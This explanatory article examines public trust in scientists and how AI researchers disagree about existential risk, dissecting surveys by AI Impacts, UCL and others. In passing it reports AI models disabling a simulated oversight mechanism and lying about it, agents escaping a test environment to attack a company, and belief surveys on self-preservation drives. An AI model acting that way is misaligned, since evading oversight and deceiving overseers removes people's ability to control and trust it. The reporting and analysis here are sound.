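# Public trust in scientists and expert disagreement over AI risk

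## Who is an expert on AI risk, and what does it mean to trust one?

AI risk is any harm that artificial intelligence (AI) may cause, from fraud and job loss to human extinction. The people who build and study AI disagree widely about the worst of these harms. Most of the public cannot check the technical arguments, so in practice they judge whether the experts making them know their subject and are telling the truth. Some surveys measure how dangerous specialists and ordinary citizens think AI is. Other studies, many of them prompted by climate change and the COVID-19 pandemic, examine when people rely on scientists at all. "Risk", "expert" and "trust" have narrower meanings in this research than in conversation, which causes much of the confusion about the numbers.

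### The range of harms

More than 100 independent experts wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence review that governments initiated at an AI safety summit. They divide the risks of general-purpose AI, systems such as chatbots that can do many tasks, into three groups. Malicious use covers scams, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from invented facts and faulty code to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Systemic risks come from mass adoption, for instance if employers need fewer junior staff or users lose the habit of thinking critically.

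The evidence for these risks varies widely in quality. Scams have documented victims. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) draws on incident records up to August 2026 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which show harms to rights, physical safety and economic assets. Incident records cannot document human extinction, and the case for worrying about loss of control rests on laboratory experiments, modelling and theory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which used work published before December 2025, judged that AI systems could not yet cause loss of control.

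People also use the same word for different dangers. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) now contains 1,725 risks collected from 74 existing lists. It gives the example of "privacy", which one writer uses to mean a model leaking personal details from its training data and another uses to mean freedom from government surveillance. Two experts who disagree about "AI risk" may be thinking of different risks.

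An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. It overlaps with loss of control in the technical sense, but either can occur without the other. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) draws a comparison with computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. An AI system could likewise escape its operators' control and do limited damage. A catastrophe could also happen while every AI system was under human control, if someone used one as a weapon.

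p(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. There is no standard way to estimate it. As *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains, each figure is a subjective judgement about how fast AI will develop, how hard it will be to make safe and how well governments will cope. It is also often unclear what the figure refers to. Isaac King's essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists several readings, including the probability that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, and that we die shortly after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine as capable as a person across the board). These readings can produce very different figures. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance this century, and catastrophe a 20% chance if AGI arrives, can honestly answer "20%" or "10%", depending on whether the question assumes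 that AGI arrives.

Even a precise p(doom) leaves out severity, which is part of what most people mean by danger. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) separates the likelihood of a harm from its severity, and argues that an unlikely event can be as worrying as a likely one if it is bad enough. Two people may therefore agree on 1% and still disagree about how much to worry, because one is reassured by the low probability while the other focuses on the chance that everyone dies.

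### The groups presented as experts

No profession covers all three conditions that, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, would have to hold together for AI to escape human control. The system would need the capability to undermine control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment environment (the access and permissions that people give it) in which it can do harm.

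Machine-learning researchers design and train AI systems, and they know best what current models can do and where they fail, though even developers cannot fully predict how a model will behave once trained. Surveys of "AI experts" often sample these researchers because their published papers make them easy to find. A respondent may have spent a career on image recognition and never worked on the risk of losing control of AI.

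Safety researchers study propensity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a laboratory study in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" switched off a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. Such evidence is more direct than anything the other groups have, but it comes from artificial settings, and many of the people who collect it presumably chose the field because they already thought the danger was serious.

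Ethicists and social scientists study AI where institutions already use it. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, mention software for predicting welfare fraud in marginalised Dutch neighbourhoods and the profiling of Danish families to spot vulnerable children early. Researchers who study such cases learn how organisations misuse a tool, how firms respond to competition and who is harmed by mistakes. This knowledge is much more useful for judging how AI is deployed than for predicting what a model will be able to do in 2030.

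Company leaders see AI systems before release and know what their firms plan to spend and build. They also have commercial reasons to keep that information private and a financial interest in what the public believes. Forecasters specialise in turning judgement into probabilities and checking them afterwards, but their knowledge of AI is often second-hand. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies and organises forecasting, helped develop the capability forecasts in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

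None of these groups has a track record of predicting existential catastrophes from AI. We can score a weather forecaster by checking hundreds of forecasts a year against whether it rained. AI has never caused an existential catastrophe, so there is no similar record to check, and waiting for one to build up helps little. Suppose one expert puts the chance of catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1% and another puts it at 20%, and both spread the risk evenly over the century. Ten years without a catastrophe would be 99.9% likely if the first expert is right and 98% likely if the second is, so a decade without one would only slightly favour the lower estimate.

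Experts do have records on nearby questions, such as how soon AI would pass a given test. A good record there is some reason to trust an expert's judgment on capabilities, but less reason to trust it on propensity or deployment. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) says that where research is thin, expert opinion can offer guidance but cannot replace research. That seems right for the remaining questions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly treats the lack of agreement about loss of control as a reason to develop better methods of assessing it.

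### What it means to trust a scientist

Trust in scientists is a willingness to rely on what they say because one thinks them competent, honest, well-meaning and open. It involves both the act of relying on scientists and the belief that they merit it. Laux and colleagues define trust as the willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party whose intentions are uncertain. *‘Follow the science’*, a study of the coronavirus pandemic, treats it as a belief that the scientist has the qualities that would justify relying on her. Questionnaires mostly measure this belief, and a person can rate scientists highly but still ignore their advice when following it would require a sacrifice.

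The largest recent study is by Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, who surveyed 71,922 people. Their scale has 12 questions on four parts of trust:

- Competence: are scientists qualified to do important research?
- Integrity: are they honest?
- Benevolence: do they care about people's well-being?
- Openness: do they pay attention to what others think?

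Scientists can score much higher on one part of trust than on another. In that survey, 78% thought scientists were qualified, while 42% thought they pay attention to others' views. *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists* discusses an older version of this finding, that people see scientists as competent but not warm. *Trust in science during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a South African study, uses five dimensions instead of four and also separates trust into macro, meso and micro levels.

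A single question about "trust" combines judgements of expertise, integrity and benevolence, and the distinction between them matters for AI. Few people doubt that the chief scientist of an AI company understands the product, but they may well doubt that he would tell them if it were dangerous (integrity) or that he has their interests at heart (benevolence). *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, which introduces a 14-item scale for such judgements, ties expertise to knowledge and training, and integrity to fairness, honesty and respect for the norms of science.

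Trusting scientists is also different from agreeing with them. A person can think a researcher is competent and sincere but find her argument about extinction weak, or share her fear because of a film without having any opinion of her. Because scientists contradict each other about AI risk, people who trust scientists in general still have to decide which ones to believe.

People can also trust scientists without wanting them to decide policy. Cologna and colleagues measured the two attitudes separately and found a link between them, with a standardised coefficient of 0.262 (0 would mean no link), which is weak enough for many people to hold one without the other. Across the 68 countries, 23% disagreed that scientists should actively advocate particular policies. One principled reason for reluctance is that, although the likelihood of a harm may be a technical matter, whether it is *acceptable*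 is a value judgement. Laux and colleagues criticise the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law for leaving much of that judgement to technology experts, above all those working for AI developers.

The sensible aim is for trust to match how trustworthy the person is, so it would be a mistake to treat high trust as good and low trust as a defect to repair. Cologna and colleagues point out that some groups have historical grounds for distrust, including scientists' experiments on non-white subjects that ignored ethical rules.

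### Four ways of accepting AI governance

AI governance means the laws, standards, oversight bodies and company commitments that constrain how people build and use AI. Much of it is still voluntary. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how they will manage risks as their models improve, but only a few jurisdictions were making such practices legally required.

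When a researcher reports that people "accept" AI governance, the word may mean any of four things. The first is support for rules, which is the easiest to measure because a respondent can tell a pollster that the government should regulate AI without giving anything up. The second is trust in the regulator, which is separate because someone may want strict rules but think the agency in charge is incompetent or captured by industry. The third is willingness to fund research with public money that could go elsewhere. The fourth is compliance with a decision one dislikes, which is the most demanding and which opinion surveys can hardly measure, because it shows only in behaviour. Cologna and colleagues note that people in societies with high trust in science were more likely to comply with restrictions during the pandemic. Most AI rules, however, bind companies. For an ordinary citizen, compliance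 might mean putting up with the loss of a useful service after a regulator withdraws it.

These four can even conflict. In research on hazardous technology, "acceptance" usually means accepting the *risk*, and Laux and colleagues report that people who trust the responsible institutions tend to find the risk more acceptable. If the same holds for AI, people who strongly trust the regulator could feel less need for tough rules. A finding about trust and "acceptance" is therefore nearly meaningless unless we know what people were accepting.

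### How to read the surveys

The first thing to check is who had a chance of answering. Cologna and colleagues used online quota samples, in which a polling company recruits people until it has set numbers by age and gender. They then weighted the answers by age, gender and education to match each country, which corrects only those imbalances. In Ethiopia, Ghana, India and several other countries, the questionnaire was in English or French only, which probably brought in too many educated people. *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries*, the detailed account of the same data, reports that the team had to relax its quotas in 13 countries to find enough respondents, for example where few citizens were over 60.

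Surveys of AI experts have a different weakness, the response rate, or the share of people invited who reply. A low rate biases the results when the people who reply differ from those who don't. Suppose 300 of 1,000 researchers fear extinction, and 20% of them reply but only 10% of the others do. Of the 130 replies, 60 would come from fearful researchers, so the published figure would be 46% when the true figure is 30%. The bias could equally run the other way if irritation makes sceptics more likely to reply.

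The wording of a survey question matters as much. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of people who had published AI research, gave each participant one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The first was about future AI advances causing it, the second about humans' inability to control AI causing it, and the third about AI advances causing it within the next 100 years. The last two events are narrower than the first, so a consistent person should never give them a higher probability. A headline that "AI researchers put the risk at *x*%" means little unless it includes the question they were asked.

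Survey results about trust also depend on how the questions are worded. In the United States, Cologna and colleagues found that people who call themselves liberal trust scientists more than conservatives do, but they found no such link when respondents placed themselves on a scale from left to right. Their questionnaire also described scientists as "people who study nature, medicine, physics, economics, history, and psychology, among other things". AI is not on that list, and trust in a physician or a historian may not carry over to someone who trains chatbots.

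A correlation shows that two answers go together, but not why. People who trust regulators also see technological risks as more acceptable, and Laux and colleagues give the possible explanations: trust may make the risk seem acceptable, accepting the risk may produce the trust, or both may express a general liking for the technology. Researchers can rarely tell these apart using a survey taken at one moment. An experiment can make this easier because the researcher randomly assigns who reads, say, a scientist's warning, so any later difference between the groups beyond chance must come from the warning.

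Finally, a relationship may be real and still too small to matter. The usual measure of its size is R², or variance explained, which is the share of the differences between respondents that a statistical model accounts for, from 0 to 1. With a single predictor, it is the square of the correlation. Cologna and colleagues found a correlation of 0.473 between trust in scientific methods and trust in scientists, which gives an R² of 0.22. Trust in scientific methods therefore accounts for 22% of the variation in trust in scientists, and the rest reflects everything else, including careless answers. University education had a coefficient of only 0.035 in the same study. With some 64,000 respondents, the researchers could be confident that the coefficient was above zero, but education would still be nearly useless for guessing whether a particular graduate trusts scientists.

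## How much do AI researchers disagree about the risk?

Two large surveys give different impressions of how much AI researchers worry about existential risk. AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly asked people who publish AI research how likely AI is to cause human extinction or something comparable, and the typical answer is 5% or 10%. A team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers to name the one thing that worried them most about AI, and only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk. Neither figure alone shows whether AI researchers are generally frightened or calm, because each depends on what the team asked, how it sorted the answers and who replied.

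### Estimates of extinction

AI Impacts ran its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *AI hopes and fears in numbers* (Grace, 2017) reports on the small 2016 round, in which 355 machine-learning researchers gave their views on how good or bad highly capable machines would be for humanity. It notes that nearly four times as many people did not answer. In October 2023 the group wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI venues, about 20,000 people, and 2,778 replied. An "AI expert" in this survey is therefore someone with a recent paper at one of those venues, whatever its topic.

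*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the 2023 round of the survey. Nearly all respondents answered a question about "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)", as well as one of three other questions about extinction. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, gives the results in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends the method. The median answer, which splits respondents into a higher and a lower half, was 5% on three of the four questions and 10% on the other.

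AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the findings, says the analysis included 1,580 respondents. On the general question, about future AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment at any time, the median estimate was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled the answers to all three wordings of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

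*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares chatbots' answers with estimates from 1,321 researchers, whose answers to the same question range from 0% to 100%. The mean is nearly twice the median because a minority gives very high figures. The range is more informative than the median, and "AI researchers think there is a 10% chance of extinction" is a poor summary, because many of them think the chance is far lower and many think it is far higher.

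The rise in the median from 5% to 10% was also probably less dramatic than it sounds. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from one round number to the next when only a few people change their minds. AI Impacts reported that between a third and a half of participants in 2023 gave 10% or more, depending on the question. In 2024 the share was 51%. If a couple of per cent of the 2024 respondents had answered a little lower, the pooled median would have fallen below 10%, quite possibly to 5%. Concern may well have grown, but these figures do not show that it doubled.

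Another reason not to rely on the exact numbers is that one group of researchers gave a narrower event a higher probability than another group gave the broader one. The general question got 5% in 2023, so the 10% must belong to one of the narrower wordings (loss of control, or the next 100 years). No individual was inconsistent, because each saw only one version, but AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the groups should have held similar views. One question also stood out at 10% in 2022, which makes chance a less convincing explanation.

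The survey's forecasts of progress are even more sensitive to wording. In 2024, respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when every *occupation* would become automatable, the date for even odds was 2098. A 56-year gap between such similar events is hard to justify, and according to Portfolio, AI Impacts itself is unsure why the gap is so large.

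Researchers also disagree about what to do. In 2024, 34% of the researchers surveyed said a faster global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, while 29% chose the current pace and 34% a slower one. The share who wanted a *much* slower pace rose from 5% to 9%. They agreed more about safety research, which 72% wanted to expand. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may still want AI to develop faster, for example because she expects large benefits or thinks safety work will keep up.

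### What researchers worry about most

The UCL team set out to avoid predictions of this kind. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted papers in four AI-related categories of an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024. They invited a random sample of 99,516 to take a survey, which ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses. They define an AI researcher more loosely than AI Impacts does, including scientists from other fields who apply AI tools and social scientists who study how people use them. About 77% of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

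One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk ranked sixteenth with 3.4%, or about 126 answers, below public misunderstanding of AI (5.4%) and hype (5.1%).

"Only 3%" needs context, because no category got a large share. The most common worry accounts for about one answer in ten, and existential risk was mentioned a third as often. Broader categories would have made every share larger, so the 3.4% depends a good deal on how the team defined the categories.

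The team counted four related categories separately from existential risk: alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these add up to 12.0%, but an answer could carry up to three codes, so some people will be counted more than once. Answers often carried more than one code, since the shares of all the categories add up to about 137%. The share of people who gave at least one of these five answers is therefore at most 12%, and it would be 4% if every such answer carried three of the five codes.

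So between 4% and 12% of respondents named a worry of this kind, and 12% is a generous estimate of how many fear catastrophe. One answer under "advanced AI" reads "I think the most interesting one is AGI", which is barely a worry. An answer under "alignment and control" concerns high-stakes decisions by systems that may not share our interests, which could describe a bad medical system as well as a takeover. On the other hand, the example for "disempowerment" is about humans eventually losing their power as AI systems become more capable, which AI Impacts would have counted together with extinction. Some answers under "malicious use" might also concern catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic, although the example the team prints explicitly dismisses rogue superintelligence. A different team could reasonably have reported 5% or 8%, but no reasonable way of coding the answers would make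 existential risk the main worry of most researchers.

### Why the results are compatible

The AI Impacts and UCL surveys could produce results that seem to conflict even if researchers all agreed. Suppose a field consisted of 1,000 researchers who each put the chance that AI will eventually cause extinction at 5%, and who were all nearly certain that criminals and governments would misuse it within a few years. AI Impacts would report a median of 5%, while the UCL team would report that everyone named misuse and nobody named existential risk.

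Real respondents show the same pattern. The 2024 AI Impacts survey, which produced the 10% median, also asked researchers how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. According to Portfolio, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% thought the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Between 69% and 72% thought so of authoritarian control of populations, growing inequality, and dangerous groups obtaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses. For powerful AI with badly set goals, the share was 46%. If the survey had asked researchers for their single greatest worry, most would presumably have named something other than extinction, as UCL's respondents did.

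O'Donovan and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion. They call the 3% a corrective to the focus of AI safety research on long-term and speculative risks, and they infer that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal technology". Their data are good evidence about researchers' priorities but weak evidence about how likely researchers think extinction is, because the team never asked. Similarly, the extinction estimates collected by AI Impacts don't prove that researchers are preoccupied with extinction.

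Someone who sincerely believes there is a 10% chance of everyone dying might still be expected to name that as her main worry, since hardly any amount of fraud or misinformation is as bad. Perhaps she thinks the danger is decades away, or reads "worries you" as a question about her daily work. Or she may be using "10%" loosely to mean "I can't rule it out", and would not defend it as a probability. The surveys don't show which explanation is right, but the last one would fit the inconsistent answers to the AI Impacts wordings.

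Researchers can also expect both serious harm and large benefits. In the UCL survey, 87% of researchers thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a 2025 survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which the largest group (40.9%) saw both high risks and high benefits. Dividing researchers into optimists and pessimists would misclassify many of these people.

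### Who replied

All these percentages describe the people who answered, and most people did not.

| | AI Impacts 2023 | AI Impacts 2024 | UCL 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | about 20,000 | 19,874 | 99,516 |
| Began or replied | 15% | 10% | 7.6% |
| In the analysis | 2,778 | 1,580 | 4,260 |
| Result | median 5%, or 10% on one wording | median 10% on the general question | 3.4% named existential risk as main worry |

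The UCL paper's stated response rate of 7.6% is the share of invited people who started the survey (7,595). Only 5.3% (5,318) finished it, and the analysis uses responses from 4.3% (4,260). In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace contrasts a 4% response rate for UCL with 15% for her own 2023 survey, which is unfair to UCL because her 15% counts everyone who entered any answer. Among people invited to each survey, 15% started the AI Impacts survey and 7.6% started UCL's, while 14% and 5.3% reached the end. AI Impacts still did about twice as well or better, probably in part because it paid respondents about $50 each and sent many reminders, while UCL paid nothing and sent two.

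Grace offers several reasons to believe that the people who replied do not differ much from the rest in their views on extinction. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. People who opened the survey could see only three pages before they had to answer a question, and extinction came up on the third. About 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 finished the survey, so few of them left when the subject appeared.

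AI Impacts asked survey respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median probability of human extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. A higher response rate among people interested in AI safety therefore cannot explain the 5% median.

This is a good answer to the charge that worried people dominate the sample, but if people who hardly remember thinking about the issue give the same median as everyone else, much of the headline figure consists of quick guesses. Grace points out that respondents who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. That is mildly reassuring, although people who already find the risk plausible are also more likely to think about it.

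Other biases run in both directions. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia were also less likely to take part, but those who did gave higher medians for extinction, so a fuller sample of them would have pushed the result up. A few people decline on principle. In 2024 AI Impacts invited people who had not taken part to explain why. Twelve did, and two of them objected to the effects they expected such research to have, such as support for slowing AI down. Twelve answers from tens of thousands of people are too few to show how common this is.

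Less is known about non-response in the UCL survey, because O'Donovan and colleagues did not compare respondents with non-respondents. They assume some self-selection and warn readers not to read too much into the results. Both surveys probably include too few researchers from the leading AI companies, an important group. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks its own sample has this problem, as these companies publish less and less at the venues it uses. UCL also found its respondents through papers.

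### The dispute over the questions

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher and former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objects that the questions in the AI Impacts survey assume the danger. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticises the framing, and discusses the survey alongside effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has increasingly treated AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Critics say that this preoccupation distracts from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. O'Donovan and colleagues add that asking researchers for a single probability treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides their uncertainty.

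The question does not strictly presuppose that the danger is real, since a respondent who thinks it imaginary can answer 0%, and some do. UCL's question has a similar fault, because asking people what most worries them about AI assumes that something does (1.4% wrote that nothing did). A more plausible version of the objection is that the question prompts people to think about extinction. A researcher who would never have raised the subject has to give it a number, and 5% may feel like a modest one.

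Grace's FAQ addresses much of Dietterich's complaint, though it does not name him. AI Impacts asked the question in several forms, and the median answer was at least 5% each time. The survey also did not dwell on extinction. Half the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before extinction came up even as an example. Grace also defends the use of guesses. People often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and she argues that a survey can refute that claim even if the individual estimates are unreliable. She is clearly right on this narrow point, because about 1,400 published researchers, half of the 2,778 respondents in 2023, gave 5% or more, whatever the majority who did not respond may think.

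Her reply is less convincing on the size of the number. In a 2023 study that AI Impacts discusses, Karger and colleagues gave people examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". With these changes, estimates of the chance of extinction fell by nearly six orders of magnitude. A fall of that size would turn 5% into about one in 20 million.

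Grace answers that this is a single surprising result and that nobody knows whether "1 in X" produces *better* estimates. She also argues that respondents who meant a tiny number would have typed 0% or 1%, and that many gave figures well above 5%, which are hard to explain as slips. Those are fair points, and it would be rash to discard the survey because of one experiment. But the agreement between the AI Impacts wordings doesn't show that the percentage scale is reliable, since they vary the event and all use that scale. Giving half of the next sample of AI researchers the "1 in X" version would test whether the scale affects their answers.

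Grace concedes that experts' predictions are inconsistent and that it is unclear what respondents have in mind. The question also covers disempowerment, and some respondents wrote in about outcomes other than extinction. A newspaper that shortens the result to "risk of extinction" may be reporting a probability that respondents mostly assigned to something else.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The 2023 and 2024 answers predate the AI systems of 2026, so we cannot infer from them what researchers think now. More recent evidence exists, but none of it comes from asking a comparable sample the same questions.

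*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the most careful of the newer studies, reports the views of 272 international AI experts in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's responses. Of the 24 risks the experts rated, the five they judged most severe over the next five years were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, centralisation of power, and false information. A Delphi study is a poor measure of disagreement, however, because the feedback between rounds encourages participants to move closer together.

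The study's experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if society carries on as usual. The study counts any outcome on the scale of a million deaths *or* $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, and a single severe hurricane can cost that much, so the result is less alarming than it sounds next to the AI Impacts figures. The 18 risks also probably overlap. If they were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one occurring would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The experts may think a catastrophe by 2030 is very likely, but they probably had the same events in mind under several headings. For example, a cyberattack that disables a power grid could count as a dangerous capability, a weapon and a result of reckless competition.

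The big surveys tend to miss company researchers, so what is known of their views comes mostly from individuals who have chosen to speak. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published in 2026 by the non-profit Palisade Research. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high. Palisade admits that the group is unrepresentative, because it used its own contacts, the people who agreed were mainly those with something to say, and safety staff are over-represented. The interviews show that some insiders hold very high estimates, but they can't be used to work out how many do.

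One small survey reached researchers after most of the events of 2026, including an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents left an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the technology news outlet Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than 40% of them put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century at 10% or more. Yet 37.9% of the same respondents named malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years and 28.2% named structural effects such as the concentration of power, both ahead of AI systems pursuing goals that people did not intend.

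The respondents were also divided about AI that can improve itself. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% found it very plausible that such a system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, and 7.8% did not find it plausible. Nearly half (48.5%) nevertheless expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Close to 40% wanted to slow the most advanced systems and another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt, compared with only 34% who preferred a slower pace in the 2024 AI Impacts survey. This difference may not be a reaction to the events of 2026, because the questions were different and even a perfectly random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points either way.

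## Why do AI researchers disagree?

AI researchers work with the same models and can read the same papers, yet their estimates of the chance of extinction run from 0% to 100%. Some may see AI as a tool and others as something more like a new species. They may also have read different things, work in communities that rarely meet, or have careers and money that depend on different answers. The evidence is strongest for the different views of what AI is and weakest for the role of money. However, most of the studies are small or indirect, and none compares all these explanations.

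### Tool or agent

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind experts' risk estimates. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. Field counted anyone with a peer-reviewed paper or at least a year of work in machine learning as an "AI expert". About 9% of respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the survey.

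Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field based the statements on objections that AI researchers had raised in 42 earlier interviews, and defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. These are the average ratings for six of the statements:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
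|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
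| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The answers formed two clusters, which Field calls the "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent" views. In the first, people who expected AIs to remain tools without goals also tended to think that we can turn them off and that warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated. In the second, people who expected AIs to develop self-preservation drives also tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

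These are clusters of beliefs, not two camps of people. Field treats two beliefs as linked if their correlation is at least 0.25, so one may account for only 6% of the variation in the other. At least 20% of respondents must have held views from both clusters, since 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them.

The labels also slightly misrepresent what researchers disagree about. Safety researchers and academics gave similar answers about whether self-preservation drives will emerge, but differed much more on whether people could turn off a system with such drives and whether today's methods lead to AGI at all. A sceptic may well accept that a sufficiently advanced AI would try to preserve itself, but think that nobody is close to building one.

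The safety researchers' averages seem to come from only seven people, because all nine averages are multiples of one seventh (1.57 is 11/7, for example). Chance is still unlikely to explain how much they differ from the academics on catastrophic risk. But seven people, mostly from one fellowship, may not be typical of safety researchers.

The UCL survey is a much larger test. O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether AGI is inevitable, and 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. Of those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment (making AI systems do what people want) as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype was the main worry of 2% and 10%, respectively. So researchers' fears are related to what they expect AI to become. But about 95% of those who thought AGI inevitable named some other main worry, and as a group they were also more likely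 to want AI development to go as fast as possible.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for the calmer view in their well-known essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but took decades to spread and remained under human control. If AI is like that, most of its harms will come from how people use it, and there will be time to respond.

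O'Donovan and colleagues infer from their respondents' worries that most researchers see AI this way. That inference is shaky because half of the same respondents call AGI inevitable. How shaky it is depends largely on what they meant by AGI, which the survey did not define. A machine that can do most human work could still be "normal" in this sense if it took 40 years to spread through the economy, but not if it escaped human control.

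### Would more reading change their minds?

Field also asked how well respondents knew four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning. One of the safety terms was instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI would pursue certain sub-goals, such as keeping itself running, because they help with almost any goal. In the body of the paper, 21% of respondents knew the term well or fairly well, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and the remaining 16% presumably knew a little about it. The abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of the term.

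Respondents who knew the safety terms were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn our AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with its premises.

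The survey can't show whether reading about AI safety makes people worry, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about it. Similarly, theologians know far more theology than atheists do, but few people would conclude that atheism comes from not having read enough of it. Something else could also cause both the reading and the worry. For example, someone who joins a safety fellowship learns the vocabulary, but also gains worried colleagues and a job that depends on the problem being real.

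The safety researchers in Field's sample probably explain part of the link. If all seven knew about scalable oversight, excluding them would raise the 15% to a little over 20%, still well below 41%. Respondents could also know an idea without knowing its name. Since 51% expected self-preservation drives to emerge, at least 14% must have accepted something close to instrumental convergence while barely knowing the term.

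Field also ran an experiment to test the effect of reading. Each respondent rated the statements before and after reading one of four short passages, chosen at random. The first was an excerpt on alignment by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook. The second came from Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning that focuses on technologies other than AI. The third came from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes a vivid scenario of the near future. The fourth, used for comparison, was a WIRED article on blocking malicious uses of AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

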